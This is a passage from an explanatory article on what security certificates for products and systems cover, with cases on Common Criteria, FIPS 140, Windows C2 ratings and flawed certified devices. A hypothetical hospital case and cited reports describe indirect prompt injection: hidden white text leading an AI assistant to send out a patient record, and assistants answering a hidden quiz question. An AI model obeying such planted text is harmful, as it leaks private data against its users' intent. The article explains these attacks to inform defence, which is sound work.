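# Security certification of software and AI systems: what certificates for parts and for whole systems cover

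## What does a security certificate say, and who says it?

A security certificate is a statement, by a body other than the maker, that a named object meets named security requirements. The object can be a chip, a program, a company's way of running its affairs or, less often, a whole installation in daily use. Certificates exist because buyers can rarely check such things themselves: a government ordering passports has no easy way to attack the chip inside them, and a shop choosing a payment terminal has no laboratory. (Computing has another thing of the same name, the digital file with which a website proves its identity. That file vouches for a name and a key, and nobody need have tested the website's security to issue it.)

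Most certificates cover one part of a larger system, such as a server chip's resistance to tampering. The people who rely on them usually want to know about the whole system, for instance whether it keeps patient records private. How much the chip's certificate helps answer that question depends on who checked the chip, what they checked, against which requirements, and when. A logo on a brochure leaves out these details.

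### From requirements to certificate

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Its *Conformity assessment* (2020) uses "conformity assessment" as the general term and defines it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is any need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a technical specification, and it can be detailed or general. It doesn't have to be demanding, so a product can earn a legitimate certificate by meeting an easy requirement.

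ISO also classifies checkers by their interest in the result. A first party makes, owns or sells the object, and a consultant working under that party's control still counts as first party. A second party has an interest as a user, such as a purchaser or a regulator acting for consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. ISO calls a maker's statement about its own product a declaration and reserves the term certification for a third party's statement.

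The EUCC, the European Union's security certification scheme for IT products, is based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of such products. The European Commission set out the scheme's rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The maker first writes a security target, which lists the security requirements it claims the product meets. It may write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. An evaluation laboratory then examines the product against the security target. The laboratory runs its own functional tests, looks for exploitable weaknesses and records its findings in a technical report.

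After the laboratory gives its verdict, a certification body reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. It checks that the laboratory's reports agree with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the criteria correctly, but it need not repeat the tests. With each certificate, it writes a certification report for users. The Commission does not allow makers to assess themselves under this scheme.

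Certification bodies are themselves checked through accreditation, which ISO explains as formal recognition by an independent body that a certification body works to international standards. Laboratories need accreditation too. For the EUCC, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes requirements under which a national accreditation body assesses each laboratory's technical competence against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. For certificates at "high", the upper of the scheme's two levels, a national authority must also authorise both the laboratory and the certification body, after interviews and a review of at least one pilot job. The national authorities continue monitoring afterwards and check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year.

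Accreditation assesses the certifier, not the product. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" holds a certificate from some other body. That body may not be accredited, unless the scheme requires it, as the EUCC does. ISO considers accreditation useful but not compulsory, and does not treat its absence as proof that a certifier is bad.

The chain is newer for AI. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts more than 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Independent third parties make up a relatively small portion of that market, and firms that build or deploy AI also do this work themselves. After the roadmap appeared, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was still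 developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Readers of an "AI assurance" document therefore have to find out whether an independent party wrote it and, if so, whether anyone had vetted that party.

### Products, organisations and systems in use

According to ISO, conformity assessment can apply to products, services, data, designs, claims, people and whole organisations, in any combination. For security, the difference between a product, an organisation and a system in use matters most.

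A product certificate covers a specific version of a product. Under the EUCC, the maker must promise that every unit sold with reference to the certificate is strictly identical to the one that was certified. An organisation usually receives a management-system certificate, in which an auditor confirms that it runs its procedures as a standard requires. ISO/IEC 27001 is such a standard for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is one for AI. The auditor looks at policies, records and people, and may never test a product. Approval of a whole system in use is rarer; one example is the sign-off that a government department may need before it switches on a new network.

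Sales material and some standards use "system" loosely, so the word needs a fixed meaning here. A component is a part that has its own boundary and interfaces and is certified or tested separately from the system it will be used in. A system is the components in actual use, together with their configuration, users, operators and surroundings. A new server is a component, however many parts it contains. It becomes part of a system once a hospital has configured it, given staff their passwords and connected it to its other equipment.

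End-to-end assurance is justified confidence that a property holds for the whole system in use, from first input to final effect. In a system that handles patient records, the first input might be a letter received by post and the final effect an email sent outside the organization. Between the two, a lot happens that no component's maker controls.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

Attestation can mean a statement by people or a message from a machine. ISO defines it as the issue of a statement, based on a decision, that an object has been shown to meet its requirements. Accountants use the word similarly for their opinions on other companies' affairs, such as a SOC 2 report, which gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. Such a statement conveys assurance, but ISO notes that it gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

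To engineers, remote attestation means that a machine sends signed evidence about which hardware and software it is running. The usual description of the roles is in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The machine under examination, the "attester", produces the evidence. A "verifier" checks that evidence against a policy and passes the result to a "relying party", which decides whether to deal with the machine. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a system not known to be in a good state.

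A seller who offers "attestation" could mean an accountant's opinion or a machine's evidence about itself, which have little in common beyond the name. The accountant uses professional judgement to form an opinion that may cover months of human conduct. The evidence from a machine relies on cryptographic signatures and covers the machine's state at about the time someone requests it.

### The four parts of scope

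A certificate's scope consists of the object certified, the properties checked, the conditions assumed, and the date or period covered. An accurate certificate can still be of no use to a particular buyer if any one of these doesn't match the buyer's needs.

A security certificate may cover only part of a product. The European Commission defines the target of evaluation, the Common Criteria term for what the laboratory examines, as a product "or part thereof". The certificate or the certification report must make clear whether the certification body certified the entire product or only parts of it.

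The certified properties are those listed in the security target, which the maker wrote. Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University, explained in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, that "meets the criteria" under the Common Criteria means the product meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the defined scope. The certificate covers those claims and the process of checking them, not the product's security in general.

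The conditions are assumptions about how the product will be operated, and the user is responsible for meeting them. The EUCC's certification reports have a section for these assumptions, which covers matters such as proper installation and configuration, suitable hardware and the operating environment. If the laboratory assumed a trusted network and the buyer connects the product to an open one, the certificate is no less accurate, but it does not cover the buyer's situation.

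The time limit is the part of a certificate that buyers can most easily overlook. An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless a national authority approves a longer period, and it can become outdated well before then. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a December 2025 amendment, separates minor changes to a certified product, such as editorial corrections, from major changes that may weaken the assurance and so call for a new evaluation. A repair can count as major, because fixing an exploitable vulnerability changes the product that the laboratory examined. The repaired version may therefore lack a certificate for a while, even though the flawed version has one. Even an unchanged product could need reassessment, because attackers learn new methods.

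In a 2024 analysis, Bakhtina's team found that about six in ten of the vulnerabilities it matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after the certification date. This is a share of known vulnerabilities, not the rate at which certified products fail. Some of the flaws were probably present but unnoticed at certification, and a buyer who reads only the certificate will not learn about them.

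None of the four parts is secret. EUCC holders may advertise a product as certified only within the certificate's scope, and must stop when the certificate expires or a certification body suspends or withdraws it. Since the December 2025 amendment, ENISA must also publish the security target for each certificate, because the European Commission considers that document key to understanding the scope. Such documents usually run to around 100 pages, Bakhtina told Zorz, and a procurement manager new to the scheme could need more than an hour to find the exact version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and the exclusions. The security target does not show whether the certificate is still active.

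### A hospital and four certificates

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads incoming documents, looks up records, drafts letters to patients and can send messages. When the hospital's buyers ask about security, they receive four documents. The chip in the server has a Common Criteria certificate. The encryption module has a validation under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for encryption hardware and software. The company that hosts the service has a SOC 2 report, and the supplier of the assistant has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion, not a certificate, but the buyers file it with the rest.

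Some weeks later, a referral letter arrives from outside the hospital. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send a certain patient's record to an outside address. No clerk sees the instruction, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the letter and sends the record.

This kind of attack is called prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model acts on them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives its instructions and the other text it reads as one stream, with no enforced boundary between them.

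In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. David C argues that designers can make such attacks rarer and less harmful, but may never be able to rule them out.

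The hospital's letter is plausible. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that was in the file but invisible to a human reader. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the sixth problem anyway. The experiment shows that hidden text can reach an assistant and be acted on, but it doesn't show that an assistant would send out a medical record, which is a much more suspicious request than a harmless extra algebra problem.

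Others have used the same route with worse intentions. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users. In a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, a plaintiff hid instructions in white three-point type, telling any AI that processed the filing to agree with it. The judge revoked his right to file electronically (SC Media, *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court document*, 2026).

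All four documents in the hospital example are still true. The chip resists the attacks that the laboratory tried. The host ran its controls as the accountant reported, and the supplier followed its procedures for managing AI. The encryption module works correctly, and may well have encrypted the record on its way out. The hospital wanted a record to reach only the people entitled to see it, but that is a property of the whole system, and none of the four documents covered it.

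## How does a product certificate set its boundary?

Two of the hospital's four documents concern products: the Common Criteria certificate for the server chip and the FIPS 140 validation of the encryption module. In both regimes, the maker sets a boundary and a laboratory examines what lies inside it. FIPS 140 applies a fixed list of requirements to every encryption product, while under the Common Criteria the maker often chooses the requirements.

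### The maker's line

A target of evaluation can be part of a product or several products together. The examples in the current edition of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), range from the encryption circuit inside a chip to an office network with all its terminals and servers. The maker must state what belongs to the target. Everything else, including the rest of the same product, counts as its "operational environment".

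Settings narrow the target further. An operating system offers many options, some of which would break the security requirements, so the instructions for the evaluated version may allow only one configuration. A customer who uses a different configuration is running a product that the laboratory did not evaluate.

In the security target, the maker first describes a security problem, which consists of threats, assumptions about the surroundings and any rules the user's organisation imposes. A threat combines an attacker, something worth protecting and a harmful act, as when a paid hacker copies confidential files from a company network. The maker then divides the solution into objectives for the product and objectives for its environment. Next, the maker translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, written in a standardised language so that buyers can compare products'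 claims. Finally, the maker lists assurance requirements, which set out how the laboratory will check the functional ones, for instance by testing the product or studying its design.

The result is a conditional statement. If the product meets its functional requirements and the environment meets its objectives, the two together counter the threats. The laboratory checks the first condition and assumes the second. Common Criteria states that the assumptions "are not tested in any way". A maker may not assume anything about the product's own behaviour, because the evaluation is meant to check that. But the maker can move a bought-in part into the environment if the evidence needed to evaluate it is unavailable. The security target must then include the objective that the part works as intended.

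According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification (2019)*, the maker submits a security target and its own evidence that the product meets it. The laboratory also evaluates the security target itself, which can expose unrealistic assumptions. The standard does not cover how the maker arrived at its list of threats.

A protection profile limits the maker's freedom because groups of buyers or technical specialists write it. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria added "exact conformance", under which a security target may contain only requirements drawn from the profile.

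### What the assurance level grades

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a predefined package of assurance requirements. The lowest, EAL1, is called "functionally tested". The highest, EAL7, is called "formally verified design and tested" and involves mathematical methods. The packages contain no security functions. A product with few security claims can therefore hold a high EAL if the laboratory checked those claims thoroughly, and two products with the same EAL may protect against quite different threats.

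### A camera on an isolated network

In September 2018 the Norwegian certification authority, SERTIT, issued certificate SERTIT-115 for two series of network cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision. The certificate is at level EAL2, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws. The cameras send video over a network, and an administrator can manage them from a web browser.

Hikvision (2018) described the cameras' intended environment in the security target as a local network "totally isolated from other networks", including the internet. It assumed that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to that network and that the camera's administrator and users are trustworthy. The evaluated configuration disables ten services and functions, including e-mail, file transfer and unencrypted web access. The cameras do not keep video confidential when they send it over the network.

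Within these limits, Hikvision claimed that managing the camera requires a password and an encrypted connection. It also claimed that a watermark lets the recipient detect altered video, and that the camera checks the digital signature on new firmware before installing it.

The certification report by SERTIT (2018) shows what the EAL2 evaluation involved. Hikvision supplied 44 tests. The laboratory, Brightsight, repeated 16 of them and added seven, aimed at the encrypted connections, known weaknesses in the web interface and flaws typical of such cameras. It used four of the 35 models that the certificate covers, although all models within a series run the same firmware. It failed to exploit any of the weaknesses it tried. SERTIT told buyers to install only the evaluated configuration and to look for vulnerabilities discovered since, and warned that certification does not guarantee that a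 product has no vulnerabilities. The certificate expired in September 2023.

The trade publication IFSEC Global presented the award as reassurance that the cameras met minimum standards "around security, reliability and privacy protection". But an eavesdropper on the network could watch the video without defeating any certified function, so the privacy claim holds, at best, for a network that no eavesdropper can reach.

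That assumption is reasonable for a building with separate cabling for its cameras, but poor for a shopkeeper who watches the till from a phone. The security target is also inconsistent about it. To explain the choice of EAL2, Hikvision described an environment with "no restrictions on assumed activity on applicable networks", which is hard to reconcile with total isolation. The phrase may be boilerplate, but it was in the version that SERTIT certified.

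### The cryptographic boundary

FIPS 140 covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it and manages the keys. NIST, the US standards institute, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's submission before issuing a certificate.

The cryptographic boundary encloses the hardware and software that the programme validated. According to the unsigned technical article *808bits' FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it (2026)*, the laboratory checks whether the module inside the boundary implements approved algorithms correctly, can erase its keys and tests itself at start-up. The application that calls the module and the people who hold the keys are outside the boundary.

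The standard has four levels. Unlike a higher EAL, a higher FIPS level places stricter requirements on the module itself. From level 2 upwards, for example, hardware has to resist or respond to physical tampering. A software library has no physical casing to protect, so the validation of the Go Cryptographic Module, which serves programs written in Go, is at level 1 and lists physical security as not applicable.

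A module may also offer functions or settings that the programme has not approved. The validation applies only in the "approved mode of operation", when the module uses only approved functions and settings. The Go module's entry in *NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (2016)*, a website which NIST keeps up to date, carries the caveat "When operated in approved mode". The entry also gives no assurance about the strength of keys that a user loads from outside.

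The validation doesn't cover a device run with its approved mode switched off, but it is hard to establish how often customers do this. 808bits quotes an unnamed sales engineer who said that over 90 percent of customers for one vendor's validated key-storage devices run them this way, though that figure is hearsay from one person.

### An encrypted drive in a metal case

A validated module has a public "security policy", in which the maker describes the module and its boundary. *Kingston Technology's IronKey S250/D250 Security Policy (2016)* covers two lines of encrypted USB drives at level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard. Kingston set the cryptographic boundary at the outer surface of each drive's metal case.

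The validation excludes some files stored inside the metal case. When someone plugs the drive into a computer, two drives appear: a secure volume for the user's files and a read-only CD drive with files from the maker. The maker's files are in memory inside the case but outside the module's *logical* boundary. According to Kingston Technology, they are excluded because they cannot run inside the boundary, cannot compromise the module's security and are there only for storage. A digital signature protects them against tampering.

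The reasons are sound for the module itself. But the user logs in on a computer, which is also outside the boundary. Malicious software on the computer could record the password, or copy the files once the user unlocks the secure volume, and the validation would still be accurate. In 2010, attacks on several validated USB drives showed that the software on the computer is a real weak point.

The policy rates the drive separately in eleven areas. The drive reaches level 3 in nine and is marked "N/A" in the other two. The operational environment area doesn't apply because the drive accepts only code signed by Kingston Technology. "Mitigation of other attacks" is marked "N/A" because the company did not design the drive to withstand attacks beyond the scope of FIPS 140-2.

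The figures for password strength also rest on the assumption, stated in a note below the table, that the user's password meets the standard's requirement that each guess have less than a one in a million chance of succeeding. Kingston Technology puts the chance that a random attempt passes the password check at 1 in 2<sup>256</sup>, but this is the chance of guessing the password's *hash*, a 256-bit value computed from the password. A password that a person chose is much easier to guess.

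By default, the drive erases itself after ten wrong password attempts in a row. If each guess has at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being right, a thief who tries ten passwords has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in. This calculation doesn't apply if the password is easy to guess, such as the owner's birthday.

The owner must also inspect the case periodically for signs of tampering. For a sister product, *Kingston Technology's IronKey S1000 FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy (2016)* states that the testers checked the case's hardness only at ambient temperature, so there is no assurance about a case that a thief has frozen or heated.

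### Validated, compliant and historical

"FIPS validated" means that the programme has issued a certificate for a particular version of a particular module. "FIPS compliant" is the maker's own claim, made without a certificate, which ISO calls a declaration. It may mean that the product uses approved algorithms, or that it contains another company's validated module. The difference matters most to US federal agencies, because NIST regards non-validated cryptography as giving their data no protection.

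*NIST's Modules In Process List* names modules that the validation programme is still working on, so being on the list doesn't mean a module has been validated. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography? (Hurst, 2026)*, the security engineer Ryan Hurst points out that a validated module running on an untested operating system is outside the tested configuration, even when the programme's rules let the vendor or user affirm that it still works. A single program may also contain several copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and use them for different jobs, so the buyer has to ask the manufacturer which copy does what.

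Validation is slow. OpenSSL 3.5, which added encryption and signature algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, came out in April 2025, and its validated module received its certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. In slides for an OpenSSL conference, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people to handle them.

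Part of the pressure came from the change from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3, which follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. According to Encryption Consulting, the new standard keeps the four levels and adds tests at the higher ones for non-invasive attacks, which extract secrets without opening the device, for example by measuring its power consumption. The programme stopped accepting new products under FIPS 140-2 in September 2021, but existing certificates stayed active for another five years.

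On 21 September 2026 the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to "Historical" status, as *FIPS 140-2 Sunset (Ivezic, 2026)* reported that day. Under NIST's transition schedule, agencies could use these modules in new systems only until then. For equipment already in use, *Secure Controls Framework's When do FIPS 140-2 validations expire and what happens after September 2026?* advises organisations to check their contracts and their agency's rules. A buyer who needs an active validation can no longer rely on the 2016 IronKey documents, though the change of status doesn't mean that anyone has found a flaw.

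Hurst counted 854 certificate records under FIPS 140-3 in December 2026. Only 23 of them covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two main quantum-resistant algorithms.

### Why scopes are narrow, and how makers misuse them

Cost is one reason to draw the boundary narrowly. *Chain of trust (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024)*, a study of 5,394 products certified under the Common Criteria, puts the cost of most evaluations at hundreds of thousands of euros. Expertise is another reason, because a laboratory that can test software is not well placed to judge whether a customer's administrators are honest.

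A small target also makes deep checking affordable. Smartcards are small and do a limited job, and 97% of the certified ones that Janovsky and colleagues counted reached EAL4 or higher. About 62% of smartcard products also reused components or evaluation results from other certified products. If a card's chip already has a certificate, the card maker can show that it uses the chip as certified instead of paying to have the chip examined again, usually through a composite evaluation. This saving would disappear if every chip certificate had to cover every card and card reader.

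The same freedom lets a maker exclude an awkward feature from certification. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of Hikvision, which left out something central to its product when its network camera was certified on the assumption that the network was secure.

Janovsky and colleagues also found cases in which makers responded to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing the certified scope instead of fixing the flaw and having the product recertified. The new certificate can be accurate while the flaw stays in the product, and a buyer who checks only whether the product is certified will see no difference. They give no count of these cases, so their study doesn't show how common the practice is. They accept that it is sometimes justified, for instance when a component cannot be updated, and call for further research.

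Such changes are hard to follow from outside, as one episode in the study shows. After a vulnerability was discovered, four certificates moved to the archive together, and makers soon obtained new certificates that reused the old evaluation results. A passport application released afterwards, CombICAO Applet v3, still cited the compromised components in its certificate but not in its security target. The researchers suspect either inconsistent paperwork or a flaw that became public after the evaluation but before the certificate was issued.

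Protection profiles are the best safeguard against a self-serving scope. If a government buys only cameras that conform to a profile it trusts, the seller can't drop a mandatory requirement just because its product would fail it. Hikvision claimed conformance to no profile, so it could set the scope itself, subject to the laboratory's view of what was realistic.

Narrow claims are still useful because a laboratory can find out whether they are true. Hikvision claimed that its cameras verify a digital signature before installing new firmware. A tester can alter a few bytes of an update, try to install it and see whether the camera refuses. The claim that a camera "is secure" can't be tested this way, because it leaves the attacker, the network and the settings unspecified. The standardised language of the functional requirements serves the same purpose. According to Common Criteria, it describes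 precisely what the laboratory will evaluate and lets readers compare security targets.

Even precise claims can be of little use to customers, because a maker can pick ones that are easy to verify but of little interest to them. Common Criteria warns that evaluating irrelevant properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results", and leaves purchasers to decide whether an evaluated product suits their situation. Purchasers of the Hikvision camera could at least do so, because the company had put the isolated-network condition in writing. A shopkeeper who read it would have known that the certificate did not cover a camera connected to the internet.

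## Which product certificates were read as covering more than they did?

Hikvision put its isolated-network condition in writing, but that helps only buyers who look for it. In several well-documented cases, buyers or makers treated approval of one version, configuration or part as approval of much more. Two of these cases concern Microsoft Windows, and the earlier one predates the Common Criteria.

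### Windows NT without its network

In the 1980s and 1990s the US Department of Defense graded computer systems against its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. An operating system in class C2 had to identify each user, let users decide who else could open their files, record who did what, and stop one user from recovering data that another had deleted. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations.

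Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in the summer of 1995. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* says the evaluators had finished evaluating Windows NT Server as a standalone system, which they called the "node". They were still evaluating its networking functions under the Red Book, a companion volume to the criteria for the C2 rating. Microsoft had also left some components out of the evaluation. Its *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says it did this to save time by reducing the NSA's workload, not because the components would have failed.

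The rating therefore covered only a standalone computer. But Microsoft sold Windows NT Server as a "network operating system", and the same overview described it as a complete, secure solution that included the desktop, the server and the network. Microsoft added that competitors such as Novell could not claim an environment as comprehensively secure. Although the overview indicated that the network evaluation was unfinished, a hurried reader would more likely remember the comparison with Novell.

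According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the Defense Information Systems Agency, a large customer, planned to install Windows NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes, which carried sensitive but unclassified information. A study commissioned by the agency questioned the software's security. Sarah Jane League, the agency's chief information officer, had approved the installations and said she was not aware of the study's conclusions. She defended the decision by saying that the agency looked to the NSA for authority and that the NSA had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system", but that rating was for a standalone computer.

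The commissioned study concentrated on a different gap, booting from a floppy disk. A PC started this way did not run Windows NT, so NT's access controls could not stop anyone from reading, copying or deleting the files on the hard drive. Robert Wainright, a security consultant, demonstrated this to dozens of people at a conference in Washington. The NSA told the publication GCN, whose article Route Fifty now hosts, that no operating system could earn a C2 rating unless the system and its hardware prevented unauthorised booting from a floppy.

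The NSA's statement and Wainright's demonstration are compatible. The evaluators had used two Compaq computers with floppy drives disabled, so an office PC with a working floppy drive was outside the evaluated configuration. The head of Microsoft's C2 team said that administrators had to restrict access to the power switch, floppy drive and case. Industry experts replied that users of C2 systems rarely followed such cumbersome guidelines. By then the Department of Defense had bought nearly 100,000 copies of Windows NT.

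Route Fifty's *Former Microsoft contractor Ed Curry says that the company deliberately misled government buyers* (1998) reports Curry's allegation that agencies bought versions 3.51 and 4.0 of Windows NT in the false belief, encouraged by Microsoft, that the NSA had certified them. Microsoft denied misleading anyone and pointed to a statement of its C2 status on its website. Route Fifty's *NT critic gets audience with DOD chieftains* (1998) reports that the company nevertheless agreed that only version 3.5 had a C2 rating and that the evaluation had left out networking.

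Windows NT 4.0 earned its own C2 rating in late 1999, and this time the evaluation included networking. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* lists the exact service pack, one additional patch, four Compaq server models and six configurations. It also describes the evaluation as significant even for customers who don't use any of those configurations, because outside experts had confirmed a strong security architecture. This argument has some merit, since the evaluators had access to the full source code. But experts' general approval of a design gives a customer much less assurance than a C2 rating for the customer's own set-up.

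In a press release, Microsoft (1999) announced the C2 rating together with a validation under FIPS 140-1, an early edition of the encryption standard. Microsoft claimed "formal, third-party verification" of the security of Windows 95, 98, NT 4.0 and 2000, but only NT 4.0 had the C2 rating. The validation announced for the other three covered just their cryptographic services.

### Windows 2000 and the friendly office

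In October 2002 Windows 2000 became the first Microsoft product to hold a Common Criteria certificate, after three years of work and millions of dollars of investment, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). The certificate was at EAL4, with an added requirement for handling reported flaws. It applied to three editions of Windows 2000, each with Service Pack 3 and one particular hotfix, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*.

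The laboratory used the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the NSA had written to replace the C2 class. The profile describes protection appropriate for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that faces accidental or casual attempts to breach security. The NSA did not intend it for defence against determined and well-funded attackers. The profile assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile and that users cooperate. It also assumes that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy. An office computer that exchanges e-mail with the outside world does not meet that last assumption.

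In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a widely linked criticism, the Johns Hopkins University computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro argued that an assurance level means nothing to a buyer who doesn't know which requirements the laboratory checked. Shapiro gave the example of a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black and a maker who earns EAL4 for software that very reliably paints it red. Shapiro therefore wanted people to write the result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials in front. As Shapiro read it, the profile told users not to connect the computer to the internet, run e-mail or install software from a developer they did not trust completely. Shapiro conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that commercial Unix-type systems were no better.

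Shapiro also criticized the assurance level itself, but overstated the case by comparing EAL4 to an audit in which the auditor confirms that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) quotes the official evaluation method, under which the laboratory at EAL4 examines a sample of the source code, runs its own tests and searches for vulnerabilities independently. Shapiro was more favorable in a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), which called the gap between EAL3 and EAL4 significant because evaluators at EAL4 read the design documents and check them against the requirements.

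Jarvis agreed that the profile's requirements could not protect a computer on the internet, but asked who had ever said they could. Jarvis argued that the documents stated the limits and that customers should read the security target instead of comparing products by EAL. This is a fair defence of the Common Criteria, but a weaker defence of how Microsoft presented the certificate. Microsoft's *Overview*, a paper on the Windows 2000 certification, claimed a record level of evaluation and "the broadest set of real world scenarios". It warned that certified products can have vulnerabilities, but it introduced the profile only as the replacement for C2 and did not mention the assumption that users are not hostile.

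Microsoft also submitted features outside the profile for evaluation, such as file encryption and virtual private networks, so Shapiro's summary of the profile understates what the laboratory examined. Even with these features, the laboratory did not assume a much stronger attacker. In defence of EAL4, Jarvis quoted a promise of resistance to attackers with "low attack potential".

The dispute did little to change how people talked about the grade. When later versions of Windows reached EAL4, a Microsoft employee described the result in the headline of a blog post, *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4*, as "a measure of how secure" they were, although an EAL does not measure how secure a product is.

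### USB drives that opened without the password

Readers mostly overlooked conditions and versions with Windows, but with a group of encrypted USB drives they overlooked which parts of the product were certified. SanDisk and Verbatim sold drives validated under FIPS 140-2 with "FIPS Edition" in the product name. A buyer could easily conclude that a thief would be unable to read such a drive.

In December 2009 the German security company SySS published a way to read the files on some FIPS-certified USB drives within seconds, without knowing the password. The method, described in Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws*, exploited the password check and did not break the drives' encryption, which used the standard AES algorithm with a 256-bit key. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive a string of characters that authorised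 decryption. This string was the same every time, so SySS wrote a tool that made the program send it after any password, and the drive then decrypted its contents.

NIST initially thought the flaw was in the "software authorizing decryption, rather than the cryptographic module certified by NIST". At the time of the report, nobody had revoked the drives' certificates. The manufacturers issued software updates, and NIST considered whether to change its certification process.

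If the password program was outside the cryptographic boundary, NIST's statement is accurate, but the drive arguably had a fault of its own. It released the files on receiving a fixed string unrelated to the user's password, so the string worked as a master key. A stricter validation might have checked how the module confirmed that a request came from someone entitled to make it. On that view, the case was partly a failure of validation. The owner of a lost drive was exposed either way, because both the password program and the module had to work to keep the files secret.

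News reports disagreed even about which models were certified. Nextgov reported that the affected Kingston drives were not FIPS certified. IEEE Spectrum's *FIPS 140-2 Cerified Flash Drives Have Security Flaw* reported that they were, and listed two Kingston product names as both affected and unaffected. A Kingston customer who had read the news would still have had to look up the exact model in NIST's records to find out whether it was certified.

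### PIN terminals "evaluated" under the Common Criteria

Whether a product has a certificate at all can matter more than what the certificate covers. The terminals where shoppers insert a payment card and type a PIN must protect both from thieves. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two such terminals used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme.

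The researchers attacked the unencrypted line that carries data between the terminal and the chip on the card. On the Ingenico, according to ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, they reached it through a compartment that lets the user change a SIM card. The attack should have cost $25,000, but it took only a bent paperclip, a needle, a short piece of wire and some ingenuity. A fraudster who recorded the card details and PIN this way could make a fake card and withdraw cash from machines abroad and from some in the UK.

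Both terminals had Visa's approval, but the Ingenico's connection with the Common Criteria was disputed. Visa and APACS, the British payments industry's association, said the devices had been through a Common Criteria evaluation. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that administered the Common Criteria in Britain, had not heard of the evaluation and said the devices had never been certified under the scheme, Electronic Payments International reported. Visa and APACS refused to release the evaluation report.

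Both statements can be true, because evaluation by a laboratory comes before certification. A company can pay a laboratory to evaluate a product under the Common Criteria and never submit the result to a certification body. The customer then has no certificate or public certification report, and can't find out what the laboratory examined or which attackers it considered. "Evaluated" and "certified" are so easy to confuse that even the researchers' own summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, describes the Ingenico as "certified secure" under the Common Criteria.

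American usage in the 1990s added to the confusion. Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* explains that evaluation meant checking whether a product could be part of a secure installation, while certification meant judging how secure an actual installation was. In these terms, the NSA had evaluated Windows NT, but someone would still have had to certify League's network.

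Clearer wording would not have made the PIN terminals safe. In an interview copied by Daily Scoop Online in *Researchers hack 'tamper-proof' PIN terminals* (2008), Saar Drimer said that they "clearly fail the criteria under which they were evaluated". Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson later blamed both the terminals' design and the process that approved them, in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009). If they are right, a bank that fully understood the approvals would still have bought a terminal that leaked PINs. The case involved both a misunderstanding about status and a failure of testing, and it is hard to say how much each contributed because the report is unpublished.

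### Reading an old certificate as current

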